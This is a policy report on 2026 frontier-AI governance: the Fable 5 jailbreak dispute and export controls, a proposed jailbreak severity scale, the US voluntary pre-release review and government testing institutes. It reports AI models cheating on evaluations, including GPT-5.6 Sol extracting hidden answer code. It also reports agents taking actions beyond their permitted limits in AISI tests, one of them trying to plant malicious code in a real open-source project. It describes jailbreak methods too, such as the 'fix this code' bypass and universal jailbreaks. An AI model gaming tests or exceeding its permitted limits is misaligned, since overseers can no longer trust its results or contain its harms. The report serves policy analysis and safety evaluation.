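David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and he compared what this jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

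Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, previously known flaws. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop new releases altogether.

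The most detailed public description of the Amazon research comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether the repairs worked. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws.

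Moussouris argued that this is everyday defensive work. People familiar with Amazon's concerns focused more on the final output. They told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

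During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, an attacker without Fable 5 could still have used other models to repeat what Amazon had done.

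Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it. About 100 security professionals also argued in an open letter that other models could already do such work. Their letter is weaker evidence about this jailbreak because most of them had not read the paper.

Anthropic's comparison showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, but it did not test what Fable 5 would do if asked to "fix" code containing flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A direct test would run the prompt on such code, using flaws that are not yet public, with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several weaker models. If Fable 5 found what Mythos 5 found and the others missed, Sacks would have been right to worry, even though the original demonstration was trivial. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos,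 but it did not report an experiment of this kind.

One difficulty with the administration's account is that officials gave different reasons for the control. Sacks wanted a patch. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Kessler told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, handles such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government could have considered the safeguards strong and still found the remaining risk too high, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing its assessment.

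Hostility between the government and Anthropic also makes the official reasons harder to assess. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Kahn relays a report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris annoyed officials, one of whom called her a "radical Democrat". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling makes a political motive for the June controls easier to believe but doesn't establish one, because it concerned a different department and a different decision.

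### What Anthropic changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because asking a model to repair code is legitimate, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The new classifier works, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so it is hard to tell how much useful work the company gave up to block a technique it considered low-risk.

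The company also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them.
- It will notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
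- It will help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

The first commitment is the most relevant to timing because it gives officials a chance to find a problem before the model is released. But Anthropic did not promise to wait for their approval or say what result would make it delay a launch. It had already worked with government testers on Fable 5, and that had not prevented the dispute. The fourth commitment concerns the missing standard, which Anthropic and its partners had only begun to draft.

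### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, proposed to score each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of targets or offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little work an attacker needs to turn the technique into a real attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

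In the fuller draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, assessors add up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the fault will take a long time to repair. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of the draft's CJS-4 examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

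The table applies the draft to the Amazon finding. The writer assigned the ratings as an illustration, based on the accounts by Anthropic and Moussouris, and they are not an official score.

| Axis | Evidence | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | The prompt worked on several flaws, but only for finding and repairing them | Low (not counted) |
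| Ease of weaponisation | The prompt is simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards | Medium (not counted) |
| Discoverability | Any programmer might type the prompt by accident | Full marks (not counted) |

The result depends entirely on the first row, capability gain. If the missing experiment on harder code showed that the same prompt let Fable 5 find flaws no other public model could, capability gain would be high, the other three rows would count, and the full marks for discoverability would raise the total. The draft would have reduced the argument in June to a question that engineers could test, though it would not have ended it.

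Capability gain also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds. But as public models improve, a capability that would have caused alarm a year earlier can score zero just because several companies now offer it. Regulators would need a separate way to judge whether the baseline had become dangerous.

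Anthropic also helped to write this scale after a dispute over its own product, and the rule that scoring stops at zero gain favours its side. CNAS published its proposal four days before Anthropic's, with similar axes but no such cut-off. CNAS would assess how universal the jailbreak is, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could reproduce it. The Amazon finding would rate low for danger and high for reproducibility, but CNAS gives no formula for combining the two. It wants the government to handle the assessment through CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce the attack and test it on models from across the industry.

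### What a standard would have had to settle in advance

A severity score is only part of a standard. In the bipartisan *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions that covered nearly everything the department had left open. They asked what technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether the developer had received the evidence and a chance to respond, and what would get the restriction lifted.

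A usable rule would have settled those questions before anyone knew which company would be affected. It would have named the models to use as the baseline, required an independent body to reproduce the jailbreak, and set a repair deadline for each level of severity. It would also have specified which faults justify a patch, an identity check on users or a complete withdrawal. CNAS suggests a range of responses of this kind. Finally, the rule would have stated what a developer must do to get its model back.

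Such a rule would have bound Anthropic as well as the government. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, draws on that experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave writes that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to fix them and do not guarantee that they will act at all. If Sacks described the conversation with Amodei accurately, Anthropic did much the same, and the government had no option between making a request and imposing a worldwide licence requirement.

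If the government's real reason for acting was concern about this jailbreak, a prior standard would probably have changed the outcome. Testers could have run Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 within days, and the similar results would have been a reason not to recall the models. Anthropic had a working fix and its models back online within 19 days of the letter. So even if the testers had found the fault moderately serious, a three-week repair deadline would have produced the same fix without taking the models offline, provided Anthropic had worked as fast without the shutdown.

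If the aim was to protect government systems until they were stronger, officials would have needed the power to delay the launch and a test for when their defences were ready, rather than a jailbreak standard. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before 9 June, so it could have raised the problem then. Amodei had argued that same month for a legal power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Bills in Congress would create versions of that power.

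If officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, a written standard might not have stopped them. But it would have given a court something specific to compare their conduct with, and made it harder to single out one company for a capability its rivals also sold.

When a Republican member of the committee raised the lack of rules in July, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order. Developers therefore had a strong reason to consult the government before their next launch, although they still did not know what kind of fault would lead to another letter.

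## The US voluntary review framework and the limited preview of GPT-5.6

The voluntary route that Kessler mentioned began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show new models to the government before releasing them. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 less than halfway through that period, so the company and the government had to improvise a review.

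| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing a draft order with a 90-day review window |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order with a 30-day window |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 1 August | Deadline for the review framework, which the White House says it met |
| 4 August | Officials brief selected companies on the framework |
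| 1 September | The non-profit Protect Democracy sues to see it |

### The earlier reporting duty and the 90-day draft

The federal government had once imposed a firmer duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, though they did not have to wait for approval. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called the requirement overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency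 about the tests.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability brought the subject back to the White House in the spring of 2026. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints a May draft under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days. Trump postponed the order hours before he was due to sign it. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China.

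Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it (Politico, cited in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign and wanted more oversight. The order Trump signed 12 days later cut the draft's 90 days to 30 but kept the rest of the review process almost word for word, including a clause against licensing.

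### What section 3 of the order provides

The provisions on new models are in section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump assigned the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency).

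These agencies had to develop classified tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not reach the threshold.

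The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for a maximum of 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

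The 30-day period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be much earlier than public release. Many accounts wrongly describe it as ending at public release, including the law firm King & Spalding's summary of the order and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January, 30 days before these partners get it and 61 days before general release. If the 30 days ran up to general release instead, the government's access would begin on 2 March, a day after the partners could start using the model.

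Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. Section 3 sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, and it does not specify what should happen if government testers find something alarming.

The final paragraph of section 3 states that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them. The Commerce Department, for example, relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic. Section 5 prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the licensing clause.

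Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. This was sensible even though the scheme was voluntary.

### The government's request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House about it in early June. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to a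 small group of partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI placed Sol below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

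OpenAI's published threshold therefore allowed a general release if the safeguards were good enough. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. The government held back the launch without a published threshold of its own. If its classified benchmark had existed in June, the government and OpenAI could at least have compared results.

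In its post, OpenAI also defends the phased release on safety grounds, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This makes the preview look partly like the company's own choice. Altman was blunter in a social media post quoted by the Center for American Progress, calling the limited preview "bad news" and writing that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

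### Thirteen days of limited access

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could just mean that officials received a list. Roytburg and Nolan report that the government had approved the first customers, with OpenAI submitting names and officials giving feedback. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

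The company complied but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short-term restriction as the strongest path to wider release and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

Testing continued during the preview. OpenAI looked for ways around its safeguards and for legitimate work they blocked by mistake. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

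On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* reported on 8 July that OpenAI was already widening the preview globally. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

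The sequence resembled the one in the order. The government had access to the model for about a month, followed by trusted partners and then the public. But OpenAI objected to the wait between partner access and public release. Section 3 sets no time limit for that stage, so the order's 30-day maximum would not have shortened the preview.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August, 23 days after the general release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained why the framework remained private, saying that even if something was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that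 only participating companies would get the details.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Both accounts can be true if a few small firms attended and most did not.

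Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people at or close to those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Companies were to submit models as close to public release as possible. During the review, they would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the limit on access to mean that a developer's staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model. If so, the framework would apply to some internal use of models, which few legal rules cover.

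Early versions of a model can behave quite differently from the product, so testing them may give misleading results. Testing a nearly finished model reduces that problem, but if testers find a serious fault, the developer has to repair it while customers and competitors are waiting, and both the developer and the testers will be under pressure to decide that the fault is tolerable.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them once released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. That is a reason to review closed models first, but a poor reason to exempt open ones permanently, because a check before release is more useful when the developer cannot recall the model. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports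 that officials told companies they might add open models later. Even then, a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over developers in China, who produce many of the strongest open models.

### Attempts to get the documents

Mitchell's sources defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. The national security argument is much stronger for some parts of the framework than for others.

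| Part of the scheme | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold for coverage | Classified under the order | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Text of the framework | Apparently unclassified, but unpublished | Companies taking part |
| Names of trusted partners and how officials choose them | Unpublished | Unclear |

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for unclassified records of the framework's text, terms, participants and legal authority. It expressly excluded the classified benchmark. Three weeks later it had received no records. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".

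The group sued on 1 September. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

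The second defence is weak, because a changing document is easy to publish with a date and a version number. National security is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them or to fail them on purpose, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how many days a review lasts or which office makes the decision. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but not to hide how the programme works.

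### Models after GPT-5.6

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini lists this alongside GPT-5.6 as an example of the cooperation that the framework was probably meant to formalise. Google shared the model before the framework was complete, so this case does not show how the finished process works.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges "on information and belief" that new frontier models have been passing through the completed review. Lawyers use that phrase when a client thinks something is true but does not have direct evidence. The allegation is plausible, since the largest developers attended the briefing and had already shown models to the government, but it does not identify a particular model or give the length of its review.

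In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the US government has exclusive access during its review, British testers may have to wait until the review ends.

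### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

No published federal rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the White House has denied that it grants any. Critics argue that a licensing system exists in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with both, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to any developer that refused a request.

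Some evidence supports the administration's account. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic had to withdraw its models, so the threat cannot explain why the cooperation began. The preview also lasted less than two weeks.

The dispute depends mostly on what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic is the only example so far. An official said the administration asked the company to pause the release of Fable 5 and failed to persuade it. A worldwide licence requirement followed. One case cannot prove that every refusal would bring a penalty, especially when the government could point to a reported jailbreak and had a long quarrel with the company. But OpenAI had to answer a government request of its own only two weeks later, and its managers could see the risk without proof. Kessler's remark in July about the department's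 "tools" would have done little to reassure them.

The critics have the better argument about GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave up its planned launch, submitted its customers' names, changed its product and waited until officials were satisfied. The White House is right that no law required any of this, but a company facing a possible shutdown has little choice but to accept a short delay.

The review gave OpenAI none of the protections of licensing, in which the authority normally has to publish its criteria, decide within a set time and give reasons that the applicant can challenge. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that a system without published criteria or an appeal would let the government favour some companies over others. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before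 an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to find out.

The label fits less well outside the small group of companies with the most capable closed models. Axios' sources expected many developers of less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and open-weight developers are exempt for now. The completed framework may also contain deadlines and grounds for decisions that OpenAI lacked in June. If so, publishing them would be the easiest way for the White House to answer its critics.

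### How far a secret standard can guide a developer

A developer that has read the framework can at least follow its procedure by preparing a secure environment, keeping access logs and leaving room in its schedule. While a model is still in development, the developer can also ask the government whether it is likely to count as covered. This gives the developer an answer about its own model without having to work out the general rule.

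The benchmark determines which models the government wants to examine, but section 3 contains no test for which of them are safe to release. A developer could learn in April that its model is covered and still not know in June whether officials will accept 1,000 hours of unsuccessful jailbreak attempts or expect 2,000. Declassifying the whole benchmark would not solve this problem. The framework might contain such a test, but two people familiar with the August briefing told Mitchell that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how it would work. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

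Companies can learn from experience instead. Altman said in July that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and predicted that OpenAI's next release would go more smoothly because the company now understood what to do. He may well be right about OpenAI, but a new developer cannot learn from changes that OpenAI never described, which is the practical basis for Stan's argument that secrecy helps the largest companies. If firms that were not at the briefing also decide not to volunteer for a review they know nothing about, as some in the industry warned Semafor could happen, the government would not review models from the developers it knows least well.

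Officials could give much better guidance without revealing the secret tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes what a model must be able to do to reach the Critical level, and the company can still keep its test questions private. The NSA could publish a similar description of its threshold, and say what evidence about safeguards it expects and how long it will take to respond.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes two further changes. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and judge which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. First, Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Second, NIST would publish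 criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outside assessment would add time and expense, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. Decisions about which models are covered would be more reliable, but the government would still have to state what a covered model needs before its developer can release it.

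## Testing by government institutes before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) are small technical government bodies that test frontier models, often before the public can use them. CAISI staff tested GPT-5.6 during its limited preview. Developers choose whether to give either body a model, and neither has a general power to stop a release.

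### The agreements behind the tests

Britain started testing before the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, and in April the British and American governments agreed to run joint tests and share access, according to AISI's account of its work. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

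On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it has testing agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments.

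CAISI does this on a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head.

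### What testers receive and what they try

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers also need the version that the public will get, so that they can check whether its safeguards work by trying to break them.

Some outside testers get more access than this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received the final model, as well as a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem). OpenAI also answered questions about its internal practices and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

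AISI tests models' cybersecurity skills with short exercises graded from apprentice to expert level. The UK government reports that models' success rate on the apprentice exercises rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes other tasks that test whether a model can carry out simplified AI research or copy itself to other computers.

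One useful measure of a model's safeguards is how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

### The joint tests of late 2024

On 19 November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both evaluations tested biology, cybersecurity and software development capabilities, and the Claude evaluation also tested safeguards.

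In one part of the testing, the American team gave each model 40 public hacking exercises, in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 (32.5 per cent), against 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. o1 solved 18 (45 per cent), including three cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison had solved.

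From those results, the institutes could tell whether a new model was better at hacking than existing ones, but not whether 18 out of 40 was too many, because they had not set a limit. They also warned that their time and resources had been limited, and that longer tests might change their conclusions.

The public saw these findings only after the models were released. Anthropic released its model on 22 October, 28 days before the joint report on it, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before the report on that model. The first customers therefore started using the models without anything the companies had learned from the testers in advance.

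### Flaws that testers found in 2025 and 2026

Later tests led more directly to fixes. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that both institutes had tested several versions of its classifiers before it deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards because patching that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

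In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It used this access to learn how the system worked, but did its main testing after release. In the version customers were already using, it found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with a hijacking technique to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of learning about them.

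In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to comply with harmful cybersecurity requests. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the launch, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration fault. A few more days might have allowed AISI to complete the check.

AISI tested models without safeguards in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI later found that GPT-5.5 could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results apply best to poorly protected networks.

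Testing a dangerous model can be dangerous. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a routine AISI cybersecurity test in which the models had internet access and no filters against misuse. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and found no evidence of harm. It has since tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. These precautions are necessary, but they take up some of the time and staff available for testing.

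### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code editor, let it work for longer, and sometimes train it further on the task. A model that fails with a poor set-up may succeed with a better one, which attackers will have months to find.

The set-up of a test can affect the score as much as the model does. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes two scores for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles: 63 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99 per cent with another. A tester who had tried only the first harness would have badly underestimated the model.

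Testers also limit the computing power a model can use on each attempt, usually to save money. They measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a study of seven models on its cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. AISI later found that these limits also affect how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

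A short test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails may still succeed under other conditions. It may also fail by chance when there are few attempts. Suppose a model can complete an attack 5 per cent of the time. Testers who make ten attempts have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.95^10), while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100).

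Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

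| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed would have depended on a scoring rule that testers could reasonably dispute.

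### How much time testers get

Neither institute has a public minimum period for a test, and the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order are only a maximum.

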